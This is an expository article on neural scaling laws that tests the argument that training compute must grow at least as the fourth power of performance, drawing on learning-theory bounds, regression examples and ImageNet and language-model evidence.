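# How fast can error fall with compute? Theoretical bounds on scaling laws and the ImageNet evidence

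## Error, training compute and power laws

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates the error of a neural network to the resources used to train it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to bring the outputs closer to the correct ones. Researchers have found repeatedly that error falls along a smooth curve as they add parameters, examples and computation. The curve is usually close to a power law, in which error shrinks by a fixed factor each time computation grows by another fixed factor.

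It is less clear how steep the curve can be. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) argued from learning theory that computation must grow at least as the fourth power of performance. They then estimated from published image recognition results that it had actually grown as roughly the ninth power. Comparing the two requires a few definitions.

### Compute, model size and error

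Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and model size, N, is its number of parameters. As a rule of thumb for large language models, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count about six operations per parameter for every token of training text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Two of the six are the multiplication and the addition that each parameter needs when the network makes a prediction. The other four belong to the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations as the prediction. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters once on 23 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 1.5 billion × 23 billion operations, or about 2 × 10^20. A machine that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about two and a half days.

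Compute is a count of operations, so it does not depend on the price or speed of the hardware. Researchers often don't report it, so Thompson and colleagues had to substitute either the number of operations in a single pass through the network or the number of processors multiplied by their speed and running time.

The measure of error, E, depends on the task. In image classification the usual measure is top-1 error, the share of test images for which the model's first guess is not the recorded label. The best-known test is ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes and has been the basis of a recognition contest since 2010. When Thompson and colleagues made their projections, the lowest error rate on ImageNet was 11.5%.

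When a model predicts a number, statisticians usually measure its error by averaging the squared differences between prediction and truth, which gives the mean squared error (MSE). The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE, so an RMSE that falls as C^(−0.25) is equivalent to an MSE that falls as C^(−0.5). For language models, researchers use the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity, averaged over text that the model did not see in training. This loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

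Thompson and colleagues measure performance as one divided by the error. Cutting error from 20% to 10% therefore doubles performance, even though accuracy rises only from 80% to 90%.

### Reading the exponent

The simplest scaling law is

E = k·C^(−β)

The constant k sets the general level of the error, and the scaling exponent β sets how fast it falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log E = log k − β·log C, a straight line with slope −β. This is why authors plot scaling laws on log-log axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Suppose β is 0.25 and a model has 40% error. Sixteen times the compute brings the error to 20%, another factor of 16 brings it to 10%, and another to 5%. On ordinary axes this curve falls steeply and then appears to stall, even though each 16-fold increase in compute still halves the error.

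Data that form a straight line on a log-log plot may not follow a power law, because other curves can look straight over a limited range. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a curve in which compute grows exponentially with performance, and it matched their data about as well as the power law did. For 5% error on ImageNet, however, the power law projected 10^19 billion operations and the exponential curve projected 10^27 billion.

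Solving the power law for compute gives C = (k/E)^(1/β). Compute grows as performance, 1/E, raised to the cost power p = 1/β, so halving the error multiplies compute by 2^p.

| Scaling exponent β | Cost power p | Halving the error multiplies compute by | Ten times the compute lowers error by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 16 | 44% |
| 0.111 | 9 | 512 | 23% |
| 0.08 | 12.5 | about 5,800 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 20 | about 1 million | 11% |

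Error falls faster with compute when β is large and p is small. A small error in measuring β can change p a lot. For example, a fit that puts β at 0.04 instead of 0.05 moves p from 20 to 25, which makes the factor by which compute must grow to halve the error 32 times larger.

### The error floor

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) divides the curve of error against training data into three regions. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. In the middle region, error follows a power law. In the last, error stops falling however much data is added, partly because the task itself may be unpredictable to some degree (the Bayes error) and partly because some labels are wrong, so a correct answer can be counted as a mistake. The paper's experiments reached the last region on toy problems but not on any real task.

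The general form of a scaling law therefore has an extra term:

E = E0 + k·C^(−β)

E0 is the error floor, the error that no amount of compute or data removes. The power law describes the excess error, E − E0. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) used the same form for models of images, video and mathematics problems, calling E0 the irreducible loss and E − E0 the reducible loss. *Effective Frontiers* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines the excess the same way, as total test loss minus the entropy of the data, which is the random part that no model can predict.

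Ignoring the floor makes the estimated β too small. Take a floor of 5%, an initial excess error of 20% and a β of 0.25. With 256 times the compute, the excess falls to 5% and the total to 10%. With 4,096 times the compute, the excess is 2.5% and the total 7.5%. A straight line through those last two totals on a log-log plot has a slope of about 0.10, which would imply a p between 9 and 10, even though the excess error fell with p = 4 throughout. In general, the slope of the total error at any point is β multiplied by the share of the error that is still excess, so the curve flattens as a model nears its floor. *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) shows the same effect in a simplified problem of recovering a signal from noisy data, where the exponents were smaller for the total error than for the error above the best achievable.

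Nobody observes E0 directly, so researchers usually estimate it from the bend in the curve, along with k and β. Henighan and colleagues checked their estimates by fitting E0 twice, once against model size and once against compute. For images of 16 by 16 pixels, both fits gave 2.64 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). For mathematics problems, the fits gave 0.28 and 0.14, a discrepancy that may come from a training setting. For language, they could not obtain a meaningful estimate.

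A floor also applies only to a particular measure of error. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image-generating models to classify ImageNet pictures, the classification loss kept falling as a power of model size, even at sizes where the generative loss had almost flattened out.

### Lower and upper bounds

A lower bound is a value that a quantity cannot go below, and an upper bound is one that it cannot exceed. In learning theory, an upper bound on error guarantees that a certain method will do at least this well with a given amount of data or compute. Such a guarantee can be true but useless, like a proof that a classifier will get no more than 100% of its images wrong. Hestness and colleagues found that the assumptions behind the theoretical guarantees were often too strict for real applications, which left the bounds loose or even vacuous.

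A lower bound on error means that no method meeting the bound's assumptions can have a lower error, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The bound does not apply to other methods.

Such a bound is also a lower bound on compute. If E is at least C^(−1/4) for every method of some kind, with compute in arbitrary units, then C is at least (1/E)^4. These methods therefore need at least 10,000 units to reach 10% error and at least 160,000 to reach 5%.

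The claim that error cannot keep falling faster than C^(−1/4) puts an upper bound of 0.25 on β and a lower bound of 4 on p. Thompson and colleagues write their lower bound as O(Performance^4), meaning "at least the fourth power", although computer scientists ordinarily use O for upper bounds and Ω for lower ones.

A measured p of 9 is consistent with a lower bound of 4 but does not confirm it, because 9 would be equally consistent with a lower bound of 2 or 8. Even a measured p of 3 would not immediately refute the bound, because a method that starts far above the limit can approach it quickly for a while. To contradict the bound, p would have to stay below 4 however far compute grew, or the error would have to fall below the limit itself. Checking whether the error is below the limit requires knowing the constant k, which arguments about exponents usually leave out.

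### Why forecasters care about the exponent

Much of the interest in these curves goes back to Kaplan and colleagues, who trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of web text. They found that the loss fell as a power of model size, of data and of compute, as long as neither of the other two was limiting performance. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, and the trend held over eight orders of magnitude. The loss showed no sign of levelling off, though they noted that it eventually must, because text is never perfectly predictable. They had no solid theoretical explanation for these laws, but they described the result as a "predictive framework", since a developer could fit the line to small training runs and use it to estimate the loss of a much larger one.

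Any such extrapolation depends heavily on the exponent, which researchers have to estimate from scattered data. Thompson and colleagues projected that cutting ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5% would take about 100,000 times more computing, and concluded that deep learning could not get there along current trends. Error has to fall by a factor of 2.3. At p = 4 this takes 28 times the compute, an ordinary upgrade, and at p = 9 about 1,800 times. A factor of 100,000 corresponds to a p of about 14, which is what Thompson and colleagues obtained for ImageNet when they measured compute by hardware and running time.

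Forecasters now apply similar reasoning to language models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a model's loss before fine-tuning, and proposed this loss as a common yardstick for AI developers. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 language-model paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he considers loss a good tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on development.

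*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the OpenAI figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. These slopes are not scaling exponents, because the lines are plotted against release date and so combine growth in compute with improvements in method. Either could make a line steeper.

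Two questions about β therefore need separate answers. The first is where a theoretical limit on β could come from and which kinds of model it would cover. The second is whether any measurement so far, on ImageNet or elsewhere, is suitable for testing such a limit.

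## The argument that compute must grow as the fourth power of performance

The limit of 4 on the cost power is the product of two squares. One comes from statistics, because halving the error takes about four times as many training examples. The other comes from the size of neural networks, which has to grow along with the data. Thompson and colleagues present the argument in a few sentences and call it a "back-of-the envelope calculation". With N for the number of parameters and n for the number of training examples, it runs as follows:

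1. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, so C grows as N × n.
2. A neural network needs more parameters than training examples, so N must grow at least as fast as n.
3. Compute therefore grows at least as n².
4. RMSE falls no faster than 1/√n, so n must grow at least as the square of performance.
5. Compute therefore grows at least as the fourth power of performance.

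Suppose a model has an RMSE of 0.2 and its developers want 0.1. Error falls with the square root of the number of training examples, so they need four times as many. The number of parameters must grow in proportion to the data, so it also quadruples. Training then runs four times as many examples through a network four times as large, which takes 16 times the compute. A tenfold improvement takes 100 times the data and 10,000 times the compute, as Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) explain for a general readership in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*. They add that the need for more data affects all statistical models, while the rest of the increase in compute comes from overparameterisation.

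The premise that compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples closely matches how training works. Every example passes through the whole network, and each parameter takes part in a few operations. The rule of six operations per parameter per token for language models has the same form. The premise assumes that the number of passes over the data stays constant.

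The premise about size rests on how developers build networks. Noisy Student, the best ImageNet classifier in 2020, had 480 million parameters for 1.2 million labelled images, or 400 parameters per image. Fitting so many parameters to so few examples should lead to overfitting, in which a model learns the accidents of its training data. According to Thompson and colleagues, the training method prevents this. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters in small steps, and stopping it early has a regularising effect, meaning that it limits how closely the model fits noise. The network can then match its training data almost exactly and still make reasonable predictions for inputs that fall between the training examples.

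The 1/√n premise also holds for opinion polls, where quadrupling the number of respondents halves the margin of error. Whether prediction error can fall faster than this depends on the problem.

### The 2020 and 2022 versions

In the first version, Thompson and colleagues write the result as Computation = O(Performance^4), which literally means that compute grows no faster than the fourth power. They then add "and may be worse", which makes clear that they mean at least the fourth power. In a later MIT research brief, they are more tentative and write that the bound "might be as low as" the fourth power. In the 2022 revision, they write Ω(Performance^4), the usual notation for "at least", and specify in a footnote that performance means 1/RMSE. They also warn that deep learning might even need exponentially more compute, as weather prediction has. None of the three documents includes the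 constant needed to test the bound directly.

The support for the 1/√n rate also changed. The first version gives no source for it and refers to estimation error, treating an image's label as a hidden quantity to estimate. The revision refers to prediction error and cites a 2017 paper by Po-Ling Loh on lower bounds in learning theory. It also extends the claim to any smooth loss that averages over examples, including cross-entropy, based on work by Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir.

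The exponent p depends on the error measure. Under the same premises, MSE falls no faster than 1/n, so halving it takes at least twice the data and four times the compute, and p is 2 instead of 4.

The choice between RMSE and MSE matters for ImageNet, where performance is measured by top-1 error. In the first version, Thompson and colleagues justify the comparison in a footnote that relates the classification error rate to MSE, not RMSE. The footnote represents each label as a list of zeros with a one in the position of the correct class. If the model's guess takes the same form, a wrong guess differs from the label in two positions and has a squared error of 2, while a right guess has a squared error of 0. Top-1 error is then half the MSE, so this argument would give a limit of the second power, not the fourth. The revision drops the footnote and relies on the extension to other losses.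 That extension does not obviously cover top-1 error, which is not smooth because each guess is either right or wrong.

### The analogy with linear regression

Both versions illustrate the argument with linear regression, where the theory is more complete. A linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs, and the d weights are its parameters. It is equivalent to a one-layer neural network with no nonlinear steps. The standard method, least squares, chooses the weights that minimize the total squared error on the n training examples. Its RMSE, measured against the best possible predictions, is of order √(d/n).

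Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, gives the exact figures behind this rate. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and the noise in the data has variance σ², the excess MSE of least squares is

σ²·d / (n − d − 1)

With 100 inputs and 10,000 examples, the excess RMSE is about 10% of the noise level (σ), and with 40,000 examples it is about 5%. Mourtada also proves that no method can guarantee an excess MSE below σ²·d/(n − d + 1) when the true weights could be anything. The compute argument requires a lower bound like this, whereas the O(√(d/n)) rate for least squares is only an upper bound.

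In the revision, Thompson and colleagues use the √(d/n) rate to show how extra parameters lengthen training. A regression with 1,000 times as many parameters needs 1,000 times as many examples to keep the same RMSE, so training it takes a million times as long.

Regularisation reduces the need for data. The lasso, a variant of least squares, adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero. If only s of the d inputs matter, its RMSE is of order √(s·log d/n). Going from 1,000 candidate inputs to a million doubles log d, so the lasso needs twice as much data to reach the same error, while least squares needs 1,000 times as much.

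In *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data*, Meinshausen and Yu (2009) proved the rate for the distance between the estimated and true weights. Their proof assumes, roughly, that no small group of inputs is nearly redundant. They describe the rate as essentially optimal because, apart from the logarithm, it matches what a statistician could achieve by knowing in advance which inputs mattered.

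The lasso still has to compute with all d inputs, however. Thompson and colleagues calculate that a lasso with 1,000 times as many parameters as the true model takes about 1,000 times the compute of one with the right number. They compare this to deep learning, where a neural network turns its input into a very large number of nonlinear features and training has a regularising effect similar to that of the lasso penalty.

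### Ten useful inputs among a thousand

Thompson and colleagues explain the trade-off with the example of a program that looks for cancer in X-rays. Suppose 100 measurable details determine the diagnosis, but nobody knows which ones. Radiologists could pick the details they think matter, and the program would then learn quickly from few images. Or the program could consider every measurable detail and discover the important ones itself, but it would need much more data and compute.

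A simulation in both versions of the paper puts numbers on this choice. Of 1,000 possible inputs, 10 affect the outcome. Thompson and colleagues compared four models:

- The oracle model uses exactly the 10 right inputs.
- The expert model uses 9 right inputs and 1 wrong one.
- The flexible model uses all 1,000 inputs with least squares.
- The regularised model uses all 1,000 inputs with the lasso.

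They scored each model by how far its predictions were from those of the true weights, averaging over 1,000 simulations per case. The score is therefore an excess error, with no noise in it. In 2020 they reported it as MSE and in 2022 as RMSE, which leaves the ranking of the models unchanged. The oracle model needed 15 observations to reach a level of performance that took the flexible model 1,500 and the regularised model 175. The last two columns of this table apply the rule that compute is parameters times examples:

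| Model | Parameters | Observations needed | Parameters × observations | Compute relative to oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 10 | 15 | 150 | 1 |
| Regularised | 1,000 | 175 | 175,000 | about 1,200 |
| Flexible | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500,000 | 10,000 |

The lasso narrows the gap in data from a factor of 100 to about 12, but the gap in compute remains more than a thousandfold. Thompson and colleagues use the example to show that regularisation makes the data requirements of flexible models manageable, but their compute requirements much less so.

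Mourtada's formula provides a check on the least-squares figures. It gives an excess MSE of 10/(15 − 10 − 1), or 2.5 times the noise variance, for the oracle model and 1,000/(1,500 − 1,000 − 1), or about 2.0 times, for the flexible model. These values are close, as in the simulation. Both models also fit poorly, with excess errors at least twice the noise variance, so the counts of 15, 175 and 1,500 come from a comparison at low accuracy.

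The expert model learns fast but then stops improving because it omits one of the ten relevant inputs. If the ten matter equally, the missing one accounts for a tenth of the variance, so the RMSE can never fall below about 32% of the signal's standard deviation. Including the missing input would remove this floor. With enough data, the regularised model overtakes the expert model.

### Growing the model along with the data

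The simulation keeps the number of inputs at 1,000. The fourth-power argument instead requires the number of parameters to grow with the data, and in a plain regression this removes almost all of the improvement. If d grows in proportion to n, √(d/n) stays constant. Mourtada's formula gives an excess MSE of 1.01 times the noise variance with 100 inputs and 200 examples, and 1.0001 times with 10,000 inputs and 20,000 examples. Compute is 10,000 times larger in the second case, but the excess MSE is only about 1% lower.

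Overparameterised regressions, which have more inputs than examples, generally do no better. Many sets of weights fit their training data perfectly. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) analysed choosing the set with the smallest weights, as inputs and examples grow in proportion. The error depends on the ratio of inputs to examples and grows without limit as the ratio approaches one. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, the error at very high ratios is close to that of a model that ignores its inputs. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, has lower error at every ratio if its penalty is well chosen. But that error still depends on the ratio, so growing the model and the data in proportion does not reduce it.

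Error can fall as the model grows only if something about the problem stays small. In the lasso example, that is s, the number of inputs that matter. With d equal to n, the lasso's RMSE is of order √(s·log n/n). Increasing both n and d from 1,000 to 4,000 cuts the RMSE by 45% for 16 times the compute, which gives a p of about 4.6. Increasing both from one million to four million cuts it by 48%, which gives a p of about 4.3. As n grows, the logarithm matters less and p approaches 4, so the argument is consistent for a regularised model on a problem with a simple underlying structure.

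However, d doesn't have to grow in the regression example. If the list of candidate inputs stays at 1,000, quadrupling the data halves the lasso's error and quadruples the compute, so p is 2. The flexible model needs more compute by a large constant factor, which shifts the line on a log-log plot without changing its slope. The example therefore shows why flexible models need more compute, but the second square depends entirely on the premise that networks must grow with their data.

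Even under that premise, the fourth power would not apply until the network stopped being overparameterised. A network with 400 parameters per labelled image would reach that point only after its data had grown 400-fold. If RMSE fell as 1/√n over that range, it would drop by a factor of 20 for 400 times the compute, again a p of 2.

The comparison between network training and the lasso is also loose. Hastie and colleagues explain that in linear models, gradient descent ends at the solution with the smallest weights, and stopping it early resembles ridge regression. Unlike the lasso, neither tends to set weights to zero. For uncorrelated, equally variable inputs like those in the simulation, the error of these methods depends on the overall size of the true weights, not on how many are zero. With 175 examples and 1,000 inputs, the smallest-weights solution would capture 17.5% of the signal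 on average, no matter how few inputs mattered.

Hastie and colleagues describe another setting that may be closer to deep learning, in which the inputs are many noisy views of a few hidden variables. Each additional input adds information about the same variables, so error can keep falling as the model becomes more overparameterised, which they note is how neural networks behave. The number of hidden variables plays the role of s, and the network does not need to pick out individual inputs.

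A model that already has the right s features avoids the second square. Its RMSE is of order √(s/n) and its compute is s × n, so with s constant, halving the error takes four times the compute. The fourth power is therefore a limit on methods that stay flexible by growing with their data, not on all learning. Thompson and colleagues attach the bound to "regularized flexible models" and list methods built on expert knowledge among the ways around it. They measured steeper growth on ImageNet, and write that this gap between practice and theory might mean that researchers have yet to discover much more efficient algorithms.

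## How fast error can fall as training data grows

One of the two squares in the fourth-power argument comes from the premise that RMSE falls no faster than 1/√n. This limit is right for estimating a fixed set of numbers from noisy observations, a basic problem in statistics. Other learning problems have different limits, some faster than 1/√n and some far slower. The exponent also depends on how error is measured.

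### Where the square root comes from

Suppose someone weighs an object n times and averages the readings, which scatter independently around the true weight with a standard deviation of σ. The sum of the readings has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n, so the average is typically off by about σ/√n. If σ is 2 grams, the average of 100 readings is typically off by about 0.2 grams, and the average of 400 by about 0.1 grams.

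This calculation applies only to averaging, so it doesn't rule out a better method. *Lower Bounds*, a set of course notes by Kandasamy, uses the same example to explain why statisticians need lower bounds. Lecture notes from Purdue describe one way to get such a bound, Le Cam's method. Suppose the true weight is one of two values that differ by σ/√n, or 0.2 grams after 100 readings. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, the best possible test still picks the wrong value 31% of the time. An estimate that always came within 0.1 grams of the truth would identify the right value every time, so no such estimate exists. Any method must therefore be off by at least σ/(2√n), in 31% or more of attempts, for at least one of the two weights.

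The argument depends on the noise. If the scale were exact, one reading would be enough. Similarly, a linear regression with d inputs and noiseless labels normally recovers all d weights exactly from d examples, and its error is then zero.

### How the measure of error changes the exponent

Kandasamy gives the error in estimating a mean as 1/n because it measures error by MSE. RMSE is the square root of MSE, so it falls as 1/√n. In the fourth-power argument, switching from RMSE to MSE lowers the compute exponent p from 4 to 2. More generally, if error falls as n^(−a), halving it takes 2^(1/a) times as much data, and p is 2/a if the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data.

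Thompson and colleagues apply the 1/√n limit to cross-entropy too, but excess cross-entropy behaves like MSE. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, note that when predicted probabilities are close to the true ones, the excess depends on the square of the gap between them. For an event with a true probability of 50%, predicting 60% gives an excess of about 0.020 nats. Predicting 55% halves the gap and cuts the excess to about 0.005 nats, a quarter as much. So if the gap shrinks as 1/√n, the excess cross-entropy falls as 1/n.

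Experiments on small networks confirm the faster rate. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) trained networks of roughly 1,000 parameters on datasets with many more examples than that. The gap between the test loss and its infinite-data value shrank in proportion to 1/n, as their theory predicted, for every architecture, dataset and loss function (MSE or cross-entropy) they tried. The loss on a random sample of n examples varies around the loss on all possible data with a variance proportional to 1/n, and this variation carries over to the trained network and its test loss.

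These results contradict the claim that cross-entropy loss can't fall faster than 1/√n. They don't show that deep learning in general improves as 1/n, because each loss was approaching the best value one small network could reach. Getting below that value takes a larger network, and Bahri and colleagues found smaller exponents when the network was large compared with its dataset.

### The two works cited for the premise

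The first work Thompson and colleagues cite for the premise is Loh's *On Lower Bounds for Statistical Learning Theory* (2017), which surveys the right kind of result. One of its main tools is Fano's method, which extends the argument about two weights to many candidates. A statistician picks a large set of possible truths that are far apart and shows that n examples contain too little information to tell which is correct. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality* (2019) lists regression and density estimation (estimating a whole probability distribution) among its applications.

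The rate that Fano's method gives depends on the set of possible truths. For a fixed number of unknown quantities, the RMSE rate is 1/√n. Loh's survey also covers classes of smooth functions, citing a 1982 paper by the statistician Charles Stone in which the rate depends on the function's smoothness and the number of input variables.

Bounds of this kind are called minimax bounds. *Minimax Lower Bounds* (Castro and Singh, 2007) expresses them as a limit on the best estimator's error on the hardest problem in a class. The usual proof, used in the Indian Institute of Science lecture *Complexity theory based lower bounds*, finds a data distribution on which any given learning algorithm does badly. A minimax rate of 1/√n therefore means that every algorithm learns some problem in the class this slowly, but recognising photographs may not be one of those problems.

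*Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) derives upper bounds on error to explain how networks with more parameters than training examples can still do well on new data. The bounds use Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the best-fitting function in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1. If no network in the class can match random labels well, low training error is good evidence of low test error.

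Golowich and colleagues limited the size of the weights in each layer and proved that the complexity is then at most of order 1/√n. An earlier bound of this type included a factor that doubled with every layer, which they replaced with the square root of the number of layers. For a 20-layer network, this reduces the factor from about a million to about 4.5. They also proved a bound that does not depend on the network's size, but it falls only as n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. They call their assumption about the weights quite restrictive in practice.

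These results guarantee that the gap between training and test error shrinks at least as fast as the stated rate, but the fourth-power argument needs a lower bound. Golowich and colleagues prove a lower bound of order 1/√n, but it applies to the Rademacher complexity for a particular choice of loss and data. It limits how good a guarantee of this type can be, but a learner can still do better than its guarantee. For example, the excess MSE of least-squares regression falls as 1/n.

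### Faster rates for classification

Top-1 error can fall faster than 1/√n when the labels are reliable. For example, the inputs might be random numbers between 0 and 1, where the correct label is "high" above some unknown threshold and "low" below it. A learner can guess that the threshold is halfway between the largest number labelled "low" and the smallest labelled "high". Neighbouring examples are about 1/n apart, and the guess misses the threshold by about 1/(2n) on average. The average error is therefore about 0.5% with 100 examples and 0.25% with 200, so doubling the data halves it.

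Error falls this fast because a correct label rules out every threshold that conflicts with it, so the learner has no noise to average away. More generally, learning theorists describe a class of classifiers by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, V, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If the class contains a perfect classifier, the worst-case error is of order V/n. If even the best classifier makes mistakes, the worst-case excess error over that classifier is typically of order √(V/n). Devroye and Lugosi (1995) derived separate lower bounds for the two cases.

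Noise slows learning only if it makes the right answer hard to identify. If 90% of the labels for an input are "cat" and the rest are "dog", the majority label in a sample of 25 is wrong only about once in six million samples. If 51% are "cat", the majority is wrong 46% of the time, but choosing "dog" adds only two percentage points to the error on that input. The worst inputs for a learner with n examples are those where the probabilities of the two labels differ by about 1/√n. That difference is too small to detect reliably, but choosing the less likely label still adds about 1/√n to the error.

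The statistician Alexandre Tsybakov gave his name to a condition that limits how common such inputs are. For a problem with two classes, let η(x) be the probability that input x has the first label. Tsybakov's margin condition states that

P(|η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ c·t^γ

Here t is a small distance from an even split, and c and γ are constants. A large γ means that few inputs are borderline. If the VC dimension is finite and the class contains the best possible classifier, the excess error can fall as n^(−(1+γ)/(2+γ)), up to logarithmic factors. The rate is 1/√n when γ = 0, which allows any number of borderline inputs. It is n^(−2/3) when γ = 1 and approaches 1/n as γ grows. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, these rates correspond to p = 4, 3 and 2.

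ImageNet probably has many clear cases, since people rarely disagree about whether a photograph shows a bus or a zebra. It also has closely related dog breeds that are easy to confuse, and some of its labels are wrong. Wrong labels don't necessarily make an input borderline. If 5% of the labels for buses are random mistakes, the other 95% still make the right answer clear. The mistakes raise the error floor but should have little effect on how quickly the excess error falls.

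The 1/√n limit on how fast top-1 error can fall holds only in the worst case, so a classifier could learn faster without contradicting learning theory. A compute bound for ImageNet that relies on this limit also needs evidence that borderline images are common.

### Slower rates for smooth functions

Error can also fall much more slowly than 1/√n. Often nobody knows the formula that links inputs to outputs, only that similar inputs should have similar outputs. Stone analysed this situation for functions of d inputs that are s times differentiable, where a larger s means a smoother function. With noisy labels, the best MSE that any method can guarantee is of order

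n^(−2s/(2s+d))

A simple method shows where this rate comes from. Divide the space of inputs into small cubes with sides of length h, and fit a simple formula, such as an average or a straight line, to the examples in each one. Two kinds of error remain:

- A cube contains about n·h^d examples, so noise adds an MSE of order 1/(n·h^d).
- The simple formula misses the function's true shape by up to about h^s within a cube, which adds an MSE of order h^(2s).

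Smaller cubes reduce the error in shape but leave fewer examples in each one to average out the noise. The total error is lowest when these two errors are about equal. This happens when h is n^(−1/(2s+d)), which gives Stone's rate.

How fast error can fall depends heavily on the number of inputs, as the table below shows for twice-differentiable functions (s = 2). The last column again assumes that the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data.

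| Number of inputs d | RMSE falls as | Halving the RMSE multiplies data by | Cost power p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−0.4) | 5.7 | 5 |
| 10 | n^(−0.14) | 128 | 14 |
| 100 | n^(−0.02) | 4.5 × 10^15 | 104 |

In general, p is 4 + 2d/s, which is close to 4 only when the function is very smooth compared with its number of inputs. So 4 is a reasonable lower bound for p in noisy regression measured by RMSE, and Thompson and colleagues are right to warn that the true requirement may be much higher.

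For some classes of functions, error can fall even more slowly. When Golowich and colleagues limited only how far each layer can stretch its input, their error bound fell as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. With 100 dimensions, halving the bound takes 2^100 times the data. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) includes a class for which the required number of examples grows exponentially with 1/ε², where ε is the target error. If about 1,000 examples were enough for one level of error, halving the error would take about a trillion, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper proves matching upper and lower bounds for this class, so a better proof could not remove the exponential growth.

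A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. At Stone's rate for that many inputs, 1.2 million training images would barely reduce the error. Neural networks do learn from them, so recognising images must be a much simpler problem than fitting an arbitrary smooth function of every pixel.

### Exponents from the dimension of the data

One explanation is that images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel counts suggest. For example, photographs of one object on a turntable under a dimmable lamp differ only in the object's angle and the lamp's brightness. However many pixels they have, these photographs lie on a two-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. The manifold's number of dimensions is the intrinsic dimension of the data.

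Sharma and Kaplan used this idea to derive an exponent for model size. They assumed that data are unlimited and that a network with N parameters divides a d-dimensional manifold into about N small regions, with a separate simple formula for each. Halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions, so the width shrinks as N^(−1/d). Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which makes their output piecewise linear. When a linear piece approximates a smooth function, its error is proportional to the square of the region's width, so the MSE is proportional to the fourth power of the width and falls as N^(−4/d). Excess cross-entropy falls at the same rate.

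Bahri and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the number of training examples, n. They consider a very large network that fits all of its training data. Its error on a new input depends on the distance to the nearest training example, which shrinks as n^(−1/d). If the network is as accurate between examples as linear interpolation, the loss falls as n^(−4/d).

They also derive the exponent from linear models. Such a model learns a set of patterns that differ in strength. If the i-th strongest pattern has strength proportional to i^(−(1+a)), the loss falls as n^(−a). Roughly, n examples are enough to learn the n strongest patterns, and the loss is the combined strength of the rest. For smooth functions, the strengths fall off more slowly when d is larger, so this derivation also gives an exponent proportional to 1/d. Bahri and colleagues found that the relation between pattern strength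 and loss held in models built from random features of handwritten digits.

### Tests of the dimension theories

To test the formula on problems with a known dimension, Sharma and Kaplan created a "teacher" network with random weights whose output depended on 2 to 19 input features, and trained "student" networks of different sizes to imitate it. The students had unlimited fresh examples, so only their size limited how well they could imitate the teacher.

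They then measured the intrinsic dimension inside the trained students from the ratio of each data point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. This ratio exceeds two for a quarter of points in two dimensions but only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions, so the dimension can be estimated from its distribution. Across the experiments, the exponent was close to 4/d for both MSE and cross-entropy.

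Sharma and Kaplan tested the reasoning behind the formula with two variations. In the first, the students learned the sum of two functions, one of three inputs and the other of six separate inputs. The combined data had about nine dimensions, but the exponent matched that of the six-dimensional function alone, because a network can learn the two parts separately. In the second, the loss was the absolute error raised to a power q. With a dimension d of about 7, the exponent was close to 2q/d, so it was about twice as large for squared error (q = 2) as for absolute error (q = 1). The exponents for MSE and RMSE differ by the same factor of two.

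The results on real images were mixed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the results for simple image classifiers fit the formula fairly well. The error rate and the cross-entropy loss fell with almost the same exponent, so top-1 error did not behave like an RMSE, which would have fallen half as fast. Sharma and Kaplan also cite other groups' results with stronger classifiers, which gave an exponent of about 0.5 and a dimension of about 8, in line with 4/d. However, even their smallest networks did better on the training images than on new ones, and the theory assumes no such gap. The power laws on three other image sets were less clear.

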